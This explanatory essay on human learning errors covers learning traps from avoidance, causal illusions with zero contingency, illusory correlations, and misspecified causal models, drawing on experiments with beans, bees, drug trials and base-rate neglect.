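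Each bean in these games always had the same effect, so people could form false beliefs without bad luck. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a false belief that persists despite extensive experience a learning trap. They study traps caused by paying attention to too few features. Suppose cartoon bees are dangerous only if they have both six legs and stripes. Someone stung by one may decide that six legs alone signal danger and avoid all six-legged bees, including the harmless spotted ones. They miss a third of the friendly bees, but because they are never stung again, their rule seems to work perfectly.

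Their earlier study, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015), recruited 101 people online to harvest honey from 16 kinds of bee. Approaching a friendly bee earned them 2 cents, and approaching a dangerous one cost them 10. Later, people who had learned only from the bees they approached made the right choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for people who had also learned about the bees they avoided. The first group also relied more on a single feature. But the people with full feedback did not earn significantly more, partly because a few of them approached nearly every bee.

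A shortage of information can't fully explain the trap, because it also matters which cases the learner gets feedback on. When Rich and Gureckis ran the task on a computer model of learning, the model fell into the trap if it received feedback only on the bees it approached, but escaped if it received the same amount of feedback on bees picked at random. People may be worse off than the model, since Rich and Gureckis cite experiments suggesting that people store an avoided case as if the outcome they expected had occurred. They would then be treating their expectation as evidence for itself, like the observer who sees a red ball in poor light because they expected red. However, Rich and Gureckis acknowledge that the simpler hot stove effect, with a single unpredictable option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

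People can also neglect an option they have never had a bad experience with. Suppose a computer draws 12 balls from bag A, nine blue and three yellow, and four from bag B, three blue and one yellow. Both bags give blue three times in four, so the contingency (ΔP), the probability of blue from A minus the probability of blue from B, is zero. But people tend to associate the bag they have seen most with the colour they have seen most, and conclude that A is more likely to give blue. Psychologists call this a pseudocontingency.

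In *Biased Preferences Through Exploitation*, Harris, Fiedler and colleagues (2020) led people to wrongly prefer one of two identical options, then let them choose repeatedly to win points and avoid losing them. When both options won 75% of the time, people settled on the one they favoured and stayed biased, because it won often enough to give them little reason to try the other. When both won only 25% of the time, people tried them about equally and corrected their bias.

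In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested wins and losses in separate experiments. Both used the two bags described above, followed by 84 free choices. In the first experiment, with 300 people, a ball either won 10 points or did nothing. In the second, with 301 people, a ball either lost 10 points or did nothing, and the losses came out of a £5 reward that people believed they had earned. The table shows the average contingency people perceived before and after the free choices, when the true contingency was always zero.

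| Chance of each outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 75% win, 25% nothing | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 25% win, 75% nothing | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 25% loss, 75% nothing | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 75% loss, 25% nothing | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Only the people who faced rare losses still had a statistically significant bias at the end. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that someone who escapes a loss may credit their own choice of bag, and so keep thinking the other bag is dangerous. But losses and wins were tested in separate experiments, and the difference between 0.07 and 0.04 is small enough to be due to chance, so the results are only weak evidence that losses preserve a bias better than wins do. The difference between rare and frequent losses is more convincing, because it comes from a single experiment and is statistically significant.

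Frequent losses also helped in the bee task. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reversed the payoffs so that most bees lost people a point and only those with a particular pair of features earned them three. Among people without full feedback, the odds of using the correct two-feature rule instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times as high as with the original payoffs. Li and colleagues think losses made people more attentive. A simpler explanation is that the one-feature rule now led people to approach bad bees as well as good ones, so they kept losing points and could see that the rule was wrong.

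### Impressions of people and groups

People choose much of their company, so avoidance can also keep them from correcting wrong impressions of one another. Someone who trusts a dishonest stranger soon discovers the mistake, but someone who distrusts an honest one may stay away and never discover it. Denrell suggests this as a possible reason people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

The same process could also make people think less of groups they can avoid. Hundreds of further meetings can correct a bad first impression of a colleague at the next desk, but a bad impression of someone from a group one seldom meets may never be corrected. Suppose that in Denrell's example a person meets ten more members of their own group whatever happens, but meets only one more member of another group after a bad start. On average they will judge their own group correctly, at 0, and the other group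 at −0.141, although the two groups are identical. This can happen even if the person did not dislike the other group at the outset. Similarly, Denrell points out that a firm may underrate graduates of a university simply because it hired fewer of them after a disappointing start.

Employers can fall into the attentional trap too, because they seldom learn how the applicants they reject would have performed. Rich and Gureckis note that a firm has to work out which combinations of attributes predict a good worker, just as their participants had to work out which combinations mattered in bees. A firm that judges applicants by one qualification alone may keep rejecting good ones who lack it.

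Asking other people doesn't necessarily help, because they may be avoiding the same things. In an example Denrell describes, buyers avoid a product with poor online reviews, so few people are left to write better ones, and the poor average persists.

It is unclear how much real prejudice comes about this way. The experiments with beans, bees and bags involved no social groups, and people can dislike a group they have never met. Avoidance better explains why a bad impression lasts than how it formed.

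### What breaks the trap

Feedback on the options people reject has the best record of correcting wrong beliefs. It removed the difference between good and bad beans, and in Li and colleagues' experiment it made the odds of using the correct rule for bees about four times as high. But in Rich and Gureckis's earlier study, only 40% of people with full feedback could name the two features that mattered, compared with 23% of the other participants.

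People rarely get such feedback in everyday life. They can't find out how a conversation they avoided would have gone, the way an investor can look up the price of a share they decided not to buy. Watching others may be the nearest substitute. Goumas, Boogert and colleagues (2022), in *Predator or provider?*, simulated animals that meet dangerous, harmless and generous humans. Animals that learned quickly often avoided humans when staying would have benefited them, but they did so less if they could watch others have harmless encounters.

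Another remedy is to make contact independent of the first impression. In Denrell's model, deciding in advance how many times to try something removes the bias, because h and l are then equal. For example, a diner could visit every new restaurant three times. Meacham and Bergstrom argue that exposure therapy for anxiety works similarly, by getting people to face harmless things they fear. The drawback is that people have more bad experiences when a bad first impression was right.

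Contact can also fail because someone who meets a friendly member of a group they dislike may decide that this person is an exception. Vanlooy and colleagues therefore suggest that telling people about bad behaviour in their own group may sometimes work better, because it could show them that avoiding the other group doesn't protect them. They did not test this in their experiments.

Increasing the rewards for exploration or reducing its penalties helps less. Students in the bean game accepted 73% of the beans when good ones added 10 points and bad ones subtracted 2, compared with 63% when good ones added 2 and bad ones subtracted 10. The difference in learning between good and bad beans was smaller in the first case but did not disappear. According to *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschool and early school-aged children explore more than adults in a task of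 this kind and learn its true structure better, although they can lose rewards by exploring.

Even when people are free to explore, they may not correct a false belief. In *On the role of exploitation and exploration strategies*, Kasper, Fiedler and colleagues led 203 people to prefer one of two equally good options, then let them sample both as they liked with no money at stake. The false preference could still persist, because people tended to sample the option they already expected to be better.

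## Seeing a cause where there is none

A diner who never goes back to the Bell lacks the meals that would correct their opinion. But people can also have all the evidence in front of them and still see a cause that isn't there. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, asked 150 psychology students to imagine that they were specialists in a fictitious disease and had to find out whether a new drug ended its attacks. The students met one patient at a time. They learned whether the patient had taken the drug, guessed whether the patient would recover, and then saw what happened. Every 48 patients divided up as follows:

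| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 27 | 9 |
| Did not take the drug | 9 | 3 |

Three times as many patients recovered with the drug as without it, but three times as many patients took it. The recovery rate was 27/36, or 75%, with the drug and 9/12, also 75%, without it. The usual measure of such a relationship is the contingency:

ΔP = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

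The letters a, b, c and d stand for the four numbers in the table, read row by row. ΔP is positive if the outcome is more common when the cause is present and negative if it is less common. Here it is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the students had no evidence that the drug worked. Yet students who had seen 288 of these patients rated the drug's effectiveness at an average of 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. Psychologists call this a causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when the contingency is zero.

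### Why common events seem connected

According to Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, the illusion is stronger when the outcome is common, an effect known as outcome density. It is also stronger when the supposed cause is common, which is known as cause density. In both cases the two events coincide more often. If they are unrelated, the expected number of coincidences among N patients is:

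N × P(cause) × P(outcome)

For 48 patients, this gives:

| Share who take the drug | Share who recover | Patients who take it and recover | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 27 | 0 |
| 50% | 75% | 18 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 9 | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 3 | 0 |

People can rate a useless cause considerably higher when the outcome or the supposed cause is more common. In *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* (Blanco and Matute, 2019), people sprayed alien eggs with a useless chemical that was supposed to cause a mutation. They rated the chemical at 51 out of 100 when 70% of eggs mutated, and at 24 in a separate experiment in which 30% did. In *How do Participants Interpret Trials from Individual Cells in a Causal Illusion Task?* (Lovibond, Chow and Lee, 2023), people rated a useless drug on a scale from −100 (strongly prevents recovery) to 100 (strongly causes it). Their ratings averaged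 about 37 when three quarters of the patients took the drug and about 22 when half did.

Many everyday complaints, such as back pain, often go away without treatment. Matute and colleagues report that alternative practitioners provide 40% of primary care for back pain in the United States. Someone who takes a remedy every time their back hurts will see many recoveries and have no untreated attacks to compare them with.

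Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world*, point out that belief in a treatment can reinforce itself, because people who believe in it use it more often, and frequent use strengthens their belief. In one experiment they describe, people gave a useless drug more often if it had no side effects, and the more often they gave it, the more effective they thought it was. In another, people who had come to believe in a useless treatment had trouble learning that a different one worked.

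### What happens with more patients

If the illusion comes from seeing too few cases, it should fade. One of the best-known theories of learning predicts exactly this. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published it in 1972 to explain conditioning, the process by which an animal learns that one event signals another. In their model, each cue has a link of strength V to the outcome, and the strength changes after every case:

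ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

The numbers α and β set the speed of learning. λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, which is how strongly the learner expected the outcome, so the part in brackets is the learner's surprise. The drug is one cue, and the background (everything that is the same for every patient) is another.

Barberia and colleagues simulated the model with α × β set to 0.24 for the drug and 0.12 for the background. If both links start at zero and the first patient takes the drug and recovers, the surprise is 1, so the drug's link rises to 0.24 and the background's to 0.12. If the second patient also takes the drug and recovers, the surprise is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and the links rise to about 0.39 and 0.20. If the third patient recovers without the drug, only the background's link changes, rising to about 0.29. At this point the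 useless drug still has a stronger link to recovery than the background does.

In the long run the background's link has to settle at around 0.75, because the background is the only predictor of recovery in untreated patients. The same 0.75 then accounts for recovery in treated patients too, so the drug's link falls back towards zero. The model therefore predicts an early illusion that is larger when the drug and recovery are both common, but eventually disappears.

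To test this, Barberia and colleagues had half the students rate the drug after 48 patients and the other half after 288. The average ratings hardly differed. The Bayes factor was 5.43, meaning that the results were 5.43 times as probable if the extra patients made no difference as if they made some. This counts as moderate evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had hoped for a factor of 10 in either direction, but stopped at 150 students as planned.

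The students had learned something from the extra patients, but their opinion of the drug hadn't changed to match. During the first 48 patients, they predicted recovery for 82% of those who took the drug and 50% of those who didn't. Over the last 48 of the 288, they predicted it for 86% and 73%. By then, their predictions for untreated patients were almost exactly right.

One possible reason is that people know both recovery rates but give the untreated one too little weight. If they counted it at 60% of its true value, for example, they would perceive a contingency of 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.30, whether they had seen 48 patients, 288 or 10,000, since the two rates never change. Another possible reason is that students began by assuming few people recover without treatment, and paid too little attention to the untreated patients to abandon that assumption completely.

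Asking for a judgement more often did help. The students who rated the drug after 48 patients went on to see the other 240, and rated it again after every 48. Their final rating averaged 44, compared with 55 for students who saw the same patients but rated the drug only once. Each time the first group gave a rating, they also had to estimate how many of 100 new patients would recover with the drug and how many without it, which may have prompted them to compare the two. The evidence for this difference (a Bayes factor of about 2.9) is weaker than the evidence that seeing extra patients made no difference.

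### Expecting a connection

The students knew nothing about the fictitious drug except that somebody thought it might work. In other cases people already have a reason to link two particular things, and it can lead them to see an illusory correlation, a perceived association that is absent or weaker in the data. (People also form illusory correlations about rare groups, for which salience offers a different explanation.)

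Loren and Jean Chapman studied this error in clinical psychologists who used the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws people and the psychologist looks for signs of the patient's personality in the drawings. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reports that 91% of the clinicians said unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% said a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence. Many studies had already found that these features did not indicate those traits.

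The clinicians might have been repeating what they had read, since manuals for the test listed the same signs. So in 1967 the Chapmans gave students a set of drawings, each paired at random with two statements about the person who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The students reported the same associations as the clinicians, including the one between eyes and suspicion. They had no patients to learn from, so they most likely relied on everyday associations, such as linking suspicion with watching others closely and intelligence with the head.

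The Chapmans found the same pattern with inkblots in 1969. King and Koehler investigated it in handwriting analysis in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (2000), using samples paired at random with invented personality profiles. Training may not prevent people from seeing false associations. Watts and colleagues describe a study of a personality questionnaire in which undergraduates saw them for six of ten descriptions of behaviour, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw them for nine. Ten descriptions are too few to show that the course increased false associations, but it evidently didn't eliminate them.

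The students' mistake was to report finding a link between suspiciousness and drawing unusual eyes in a set of drawings that didn't contain one. Believing in the link would be reasonable if nobody had checked. But like the observer of the ball in poor light, the students risked counting their expectation twice. Fear can have a similar effect. In another study that Watts and colleagues describe, women who feared snakes or spiders saw pictures of these animals, flowers and mushrooms, each followed by a shock, a tone or nothing. They overestimated how often the shock followed the animals they feared, although it followed every kind of picture equally often.

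The belief that weather affects arthritis is a harder case, because the truth is less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *The Rain in Spain Is Not Related to Your Pain* (1996) traces the belief back to around 400 BC, and adds that many doctors were still encouraging badly affected patients to move to a milder climate. Also in 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky published a study of 18 patients followed for more than a year. They found no statistically significant association between each patient's pain and the kind of weather the patient blamed. They also showed unrelated random sequences to 97 college students, who tended to see correlations between them. Redelmeier told PBS that people "seize on times that support their ideas" and neglect the others.

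Eighteen patients are too few to rule out a weak association, and *Associations between weather conditions and osteoarthritis pain* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of later clinical studies as inconsistent. The review *Climate Change and Air Pollution-Related Health Effects on Pain* includes a study of more than 1.5 million older Americans that found no relation between rainfall and visits to the doctor for joint or back pain, though people can have a sore knee without seeing a doctor. The same review describes 94 patients in Lebanon whose pain did vary somewhat with temperature, humidity and air pressure. Although 82% of them said that the weather affected their joints, only 18% had pain that varied much over the year.

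*How the weather affects the pain of citizen scientists using a smartphone app* (2019) found that humidity was associated with pain whatever people had believed beforehand, but air pressure was associated with it only among those who strongly believed that pain was linked to the weather. Their expectations may have influenced the pain they reported, or they may have believed in the link because they were more sensitive to pressure. Either way, many patients may be overestimating a weak association, which would still be an illusory correlation.

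People also judge a cause by what they expect would happen without it. Blanco and Matute give the example of a medicine after which three in ten patients recover. It sounds useless for flu and impressive for cancer, because most people assume that nearly everyone recovers from untreated flu and few recover from untreated cancer. To create such expectations, the researchers showed some people 20 untreated eggs before the main task. When 14 of the 20 mutated, people later rated the useless chemical at 33, compared with 51 among those who had not seen the extra eggs. In the experiment where mutations were rare, seeing only six of 20 untreated eggs mutate raised the average rating from 24 to 32.

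### Whether the ratings are mistaken

Some psychologists doubt that this is an illusion. Comparing the two recovery rates makes sense only if the treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike, and experimenters usually don't tell participants that they were. Suppose doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients, of whom only half would have recovered without it. A recovery rate of 75% would then mean that the drug worked well, even though ΔP is zero.

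Lovibond and colleagues found that many people do reason about the two groups separately. When asked in their own words why untreated patients had recovered, people mentioned strong immune systems, mild illness or spontaneous recovery, but more than half of them then credited the recoveries of treated patients to the drug alone. In a second experiment, people chose from a list of explanations. Their average ratings of the drug, on the scale from −100 to 100, depended heavily on what they chose:

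| Why treated patients recovered | Rating when 75% took the drug | Rating when 50% took the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the drug | 52 | 40 |
| Partly the drug, partly the same reason as untreated patients | 37 | 30 |
| Mostly the same reason as untreated patients | 13 | 0 |

If people were making a sensible assumption about who got the drug, telling them that chance decided should change their minds. Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, tested this on 260 people. Half of them watched a coin toss decide whether each patient got the drug. They rated the drug at 54.5 on average, and the others rated it at 52.5. In a second experiment with another 260 people, the researchers also explained why random assignment matters and let people continue only if they could say what it was for. The ratings were 50.5 with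 the explanation and 48.0 without it. The coin toss did not change how people explained the recoveries either.

This is strong evidence that vague instructions don't cause the illusion. But people may still have thought that a strong immune system helped the drug to work, in which case the same immune system could matter differently in the two groups. Outside the laboratory, without random assignment, the objection to ΔP is a good one. Working out which other causes are present requires a model of the whole situation, which people can also get wrong.

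A different defence is that people are right to expect a new drug to do something. Lee, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Distributions of Causal Beliefs in the Illusory Causation Task*, measured such expectations by asking people to divide 20 balls among five possibilities, from "strongly prevents" to "strongly causes", before they saw any cases. People put most of their balls on the two causal options. After 48 cases with zero contingency, in which the cause and the outcome each occurred half the time, "no effect" was the most popular option. A small lean towards causation remained in the drug experiment. In an experiment about a chemical and cell growth, it disappeared only among people who had stated their expectations first.

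Prior expectations could therefore justify some of the usual ratings after 48 patients. When only 12 of those patients are untreated, the margin of error on the difference between the recovery rates is about 28 percentage points, so a fairly useful drug could easily look useless. After 288 patients, the margin is about 12 points. By then, someone who started with high hopes and updated them correctly should have become less hopeful, but Barberia and colleagues did not find this.

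The rating scale and the wording of the question also affect people's ratings somewhat. When the right answer is zero on a scale from 0 to 100, every error is too high, so even random errors would produce an average above zero. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) acknowledge that ratings are lower on scales that run in both directions from zero. But Lovibond and colleagues used such a scale, on which random errors should cancel out, and people's ratings were still well above zero.

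The word "effective" is more of a problem, because people can reasonably measure effectiveness in more than one way. In *When Success Is Not Enough*, Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2020) showed participants a single patient's headache diary. Some participants saw a drug cut the number of headache days from 14 in 20 to 8, and others saw it cut the number from 8 in 20 to 2. Both are falls of 30 percentage points, but participants thought the drug worked better in the second case. They noticed that the fall was about the same size, and a later experiment suggested that they were judging it relative to the starting point. Their answer was sensible, because by that measure the drug removed 43% of the headache days in the first case and 75% in the second.

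Both of those measures give zero for a useless drug, but someone might still take "how effective is it?" to mean "how often do people who take it recover?". Asking for predictions avoids this. The students who saw 288 patients in one go predicted that 72 of 100 new patients would recover with the drug and 58 without it, so they seem to have believed that it helped. The results for the alien eggs are harder to interpret. People who had not seen the extra eggs predicted 52 mutations among 100 treated eggs and 60 among 100 untreated ones, yet they rated the chemical as moderately effective. Some of the ratings in this literature probably reflect how people understood the question more than a false belief.

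### Reducing the illusion

Offering people money may not make them judge causes more accurately. Vinas and colleagues asked about 200 people to play doctors with 30 patients, 70% of whom recovered whether or not they got the treatment. Some of the doctors could earn a bonus of up to £2 on top of their £1 fee, losing 2p for every point by which they rated the treatment above zero. The offer made no detectable difference. The doctors heard about it only after seeing the patients, which might have been too late, but it also made no detectable difference when the researchers repeated the experiment with the offer at the start. The Bayes factors in favour of no effect were 6.38 and 4.78.

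In a third experiment, some of the doctors read about the illusion and how to avoid it by comparing recoveries with and without the treatment. These doctors gave the treatment less often than the other doctors and rated it less effective. The improvement was clearest among doctors who believed they had plenty of money for treatment, probably because doctors with this belief treated more patients when they had not read the advice, which left more room to improve.

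This isn't a clean comparison of motivation with information, because the doctors who read about the illusion also had a new goal, to find out whether the treatment worked. The other doctors had instructions to cure as many patients as possible. Either the reading or the new goal could have helped. Still, offering people money for the right answer doesn't seem to be much use if they already think they know how to find it.

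The two goals can also conflict. A doctor who wants to cure people has good reason to give all 30 patients a treatment that might work, but then won't learn how many would have recovered without it. The fox at the burrows had the opposite problem, since it dug too little to learn.

Giving people a specific alternative explanation is another option. Barreiro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to stop flashes on a screen with a joystick that did nothing. They thought the joystick was less effective if they also saw asterisks that they knew would stop the flashes. In another experiment, people offered less money for a multivitamin after reading figures on how well it worked and an explanation that modern diets already provide enough vitamins than after reading only general information about it. The explanation may have worked better than the coin tosses because it gave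 people another possible cause of good health, although the figures could account for some of the difference.

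## Learning with the wrong causal model

Anyone who compares recovery rates with and without a drug is relying on a causal model, a representation of which variables affect which. Researchers draw these models as causal diagrams. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first could change the second even if everything else stayed the same. If there is no arrow, the first variable has no direct effect on the second.

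The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method in the 1980s, and psychologists and economists later took it up. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) brings together findings from both fields. In one example, a firm advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway.

Suppose this firm sells 80 units in the high season and 40 in the low season, whether or not it advertises. It advertises only in the high season. The true diagram is:

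advertising ← season → sales

The firm's own diagram leaves out the season:

advertising → sales

The firm therefore compares 80 with 40 and credits advertising with 40 sales. More generally, the effect it thinks it sees is:

apparent effect = 40 × [P(high season | advertising) − P(high season | no advertising)]

| When the firm advertises | Average sales with advertising | Average sales without | Apparent effect |
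|---|---|---|---|
| Every high season, no low seasons | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Every high season, half of low seasons | 67 | 40 | 27 |
| Whenever a coin lands heads | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Ten more years of the same policy would produce the same figures and make the firm more confident in them. A campaign that seems to bring in 40 sales also looks worth repeating, so the firm has no reason to change the policy.

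Advertising in some low seasons as well would help less than one might expect. The seasons without advertising would still all be low ones, so even a firm that advertised nearly all the time would credit its campaigns with about 20 sales. Deciding by coin flip works because the season then no longer affects whether the firm advertises.

### Errors in the diagram

The season in this example is a missing common cause, because it affects both of the things the firm is comparing. A person can also get an arrow backwards. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a voter who sees interest rates and prices rising together and blames the central bank for the inflation it is trying to fight. If the voter only knows how often high rates and high prices occur together, more figures of the same kind won't help, because:

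P(rates) × P(prices | rates) = P(prices) × P(rates | prices)

A diagram with an arrow from interest rates to prices can give each combination of rates and prices the same probability as a diagram with the arrow reversed, so both can fit the record equally well. A voter who has the arrow backwards can still use the diagram to guess prices from rates. The mistake causes trouble only when somebody acts on it, for example by voting for a government that promises to bring prices down by cutting rates.

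Leaving a variable out of a causal model can mislead a person even when that variable is unrelated to the cause they have in mind. Suppose one employee in five does poor work, one manager in five is hostile, and a low bonus results from either one and nothing else. If the two are unrelated, 36% of employees get a low bonus, and 56% of those did poor work. An employee who gets a low bonus and then learns that their manager is hostile should lower the probability that their own work was poor from 56% to 20%, because the hostility already accounts for the bonus. An employee whose model leaves out managers will stay at 56%, and may work harder when it would be better to look for another job.

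Psychologists call this kind of adjustment explaining away, and people often do it. In an experiment by Morris and Larrick, people who read an essay in favour of Fidel Castro became less sure that its author liked him once they learned the author hadn't chosen which side to take. But across many such studies, people tend to adjust less than they should.

An omitted variable can also mislead someone who reasons along a chain of causes. In a chain where all the relationships are linear, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way. If salt intake has a correlation of 0.7 with blood pressure, and blood pressure has a correlation of 0.7 with early death, a researcher who assumes that salt affects lifespan only by raising blood pressure would infer a correlation of 0.49 between salt and early death. The true correlation could be zero if something other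 than salt both raises blood pressure and shortens life. Ambuehl and colleagues report a proof that a chain with one intermediate step can suggest a correlation of up to 0.5 where none exists, and that longer chains can bring the false correlation arbitrarily close to 1.

### Where more evidence leads

A person whose model excludes the truth can update it perfectly and still become almost certain of something false. Suppose the observer from earlier, who believes that an urn is either 70% red or 30% red, draws from one that is really 60% red. After 60 reds and 40 blues, the reds are 20 ahead, so the observer's odds are (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million to one, in favour of the urn being 70% red.

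Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where beliefs can end up in such cases. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the analysis to much larger sets of hypotheses. Under certain conditions, the learner's beliefs concentrate on whichever of the available hypotheses fits best. The measure of misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

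K = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the true probability of each outcome and q(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. K is zero if the two match everywhere and grows as they become more different. For the urn that is 60% red, K is 0.023 for the 70% hypothesis and 0.192 for the 30% hypothesis. Each ball raises the logarithm of the odds by the difference, 0.169, on average, so the odds grow by about 18% per ball.

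If two wrong hypotheses fit equally well, the learner may never settle on one. When the urn is half red, the odds between the hypotheses depend only on how far reds are ahead of blues, and that lead keeps changing. A lead of ten for either color is ordinary after 100 balls and gives odds of about 4,800 to one. The learner will therefore be nearly certain of one hypothesis at some times and of the other at other times.

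In the first case, the observer could have noticed a warning, because an urn that is 70% red gives 60 or fewer reds in 100 draws only about 2% of the time. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, so an observer who does nothing else will never check whether the best of them fits the data well. The firm doesn't get this warning, since its model fits its own sales figures perfectly.

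### When beliefs shape the evidence

Unlike the observer, who can't affect which balls come out of the urn, the firm helps to produce its own evidence by deciding when to advertise. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, prove that if behaviour settles down in such cases, it settles in a state where people do what is best given their beliefs. In that state, their beliefs are also the best fit, among those they consider possible, to the evidence their behaviour produces.

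One of their examples, based on a story by Tversky and Kahneman, is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches the student again. The two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the instructor's comments don't affect them. Because of regression to the mean, a worse performance usually follows an exceptionally good one, and a better performance usually follows a bad one. The instructor instead expects each performance to match the last, apart from chance and the effect of the praise or criticism.

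Suppose the instructor honestly praises above-average performances and criticises the rest. The criticised performances average −0.8 and the next ones average 0, so criticism seems to raise performance by 0.8. Praise seems to lower it by the same amount. It now seems worthwhile to criticise some good performances too, even if this harms the instructor's reputation. If that harm is twice the performance's distance from average, the instructor ends up praising only the best 19%. By then, praise seems to lower the next performance by 1.4 and criticism seems to raise it by 0.3.

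The instructor keeps using both praise and criticism and sees every result, unlike people in the hot stove effect, who stay wrong because they stop sampling. More experimenting wouldn't help, because the instructor misinterprets the results.

Some wrong models do no harm. Esponda and Pouzo also consider a worker under a progressive income tax, which takes a larger share of each extra pound as income rises. A worker who assumes that the next pound will be taxed at their average rate will work too much. In the model, a worker who wrongly believes that everyone pays the same rate on an extra pound still learns the right rate at their own income and works the right amount.

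Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, applies the same approach to causal diagrams. In an example that Ambuehl and colleagues retell as the Dieter's Dilemma, a person mistakes a harmless symptom for the cause of a disease:

True diagram: supplement → symptom ← disease

Person's diagram: supplement → symptom → disease

Suppose the disease is active on half of all days and causes a rash unless the person has taken a supplement, whose only effect is to hide the rash. If they take it on half the days, regardless of how they feel, they will have a rash on 25 days in 100, and the disease will be active on all 25. It will also be active on 25 of the 75 days without a rash, or one in three.

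The person reasons that taking the supplement prevents the rash, which leaves a one-in-three chance of disease. Without the supplement they expect a rash half the time, so they put the chance of disease at ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔. The supplement seems to halve their risk, though the true risk is ½ either way. If they take it on a share *a* of days, the apparent reduction is:

1 / [2(1 + *a*)]

For someone who takes the supplement on 10% of days, this is 45 percentage points. For someone who takes it on 90% of days, it is 26, because the days without a rash then include more hidden cases of the disease. Someone who thinks the supplement is worth its price only if it cuts the risk by at least a third will take it more often if they take it rarely, and less often if they take it on most days, until they settle at half their days. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium.

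One objection to the model is that it assumes the person never compares days with the supplement to days without it. That comparison would show that the disease is equally common on both. Ambuehl and Huang tested the theory in the laboratory. Participants took the useless action more often when the theory predicted they would, but the increase was much smaller than predicted. Their stated beliefs also didn't fit any single diagram or a mixture of several. For example, anyone who uses the dieter's diagram should think that the supplement makes no difference once they know whether there is a rash, but the participants who believed the useless action worked did not think that way.

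### Causal reasoning in the laboratory

People do understand some of what causal diagrams are for. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Hagmayer and Sloman in which people learned either that an action causes another event or that the event causes the action. When people saw somebody perform the action, they thought the event equally likely in both cases. When somebody deliberately chose the action, they thought the event more likely if they had learned that the action causes it. This is correct, because choosing an action doesn't bring about the things that usually lead to it.

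The direction of a causal link can also distort judgements it shouldn't affect. In 1980 Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a blue-eyed mother is more likely to have a blue-eyed daughter than a blue-eyed girl is to have a blue-eyed mother. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities are the same. Most people thought the first was higher, perhaps because they remember the father only when reasoning from child to parent.

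Some apparent mistakes in causal reasoning occur because people's causal model includes more than the experimenter's. Park and Sloman told people, for instance, that intense sunlight in a certain place makes people there wear sunglasses and long sleeves. If those are the only causal links, then once we know where someone lives, seeing their bare arms shouldn't change our estimate of whether they wear sunglasses. But it is reasonable to suspect that a person with bare arms has met less sun than usual, and so is less likely to wear sunglasses. In examples of this kind, learning that one effect was absent lowered people's average estimate of the other from 76 to 67. When the two effects had different explanations (the sleeves were to prevent malaria), the estimate fell only from 75 to 72.

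It is harder to show that a wrong diagram changes what people learn from data. Kendall and Charles showed people a table of results with a causal explanation of it, and the explanation swayed their choices. But each explanation ended with advice about which option to choose, and the advice alone had a similar effect.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, ran a long test of whether experience corrects a misconception. Their participants had to judge whether a project was a success after seeing the result of a test. Of 100 projects, 15 were successes. The test was right 80% of the time, for successes and failures alike. The chance that a project with a positive result is a success is therefore:

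(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 = 41%

Many people answer 80%, because they use the accuracy of the test and ignore how rare successes are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

Sixty-four students in California knew both figures, and another 64 knew neither. Each student estimated how likely a project was to be a success after a positive test result and after a negative one. The computer then drew a project and showed its test result and whether it was a success. This happened 200 times, with a record of all past rounds on the screen. The students' answers did not affect what they saw, so nobody could avoid the evidence.

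Of the students who knew the figures, 56% began by ignoring the base rate completely and about 5% began with the right answer. The group's average answer for a positive result fell from 64% in the first round to 54% in the last. The students who didn't know the figures started at 60%, mostly by guessing, and ended at 46%, closer to the right answer than the students who knew them.

Esponda and colleagues then varied the experiment to find out why:

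| Version | Average answer for a positive result after 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Knew the figures | 54% |
| Knew the figures, and learned after round 1 that their answer was wrong | 43% |
| Knew the figures, and saw running totals of past results | 44% |
| Did not know the figures | 46% |
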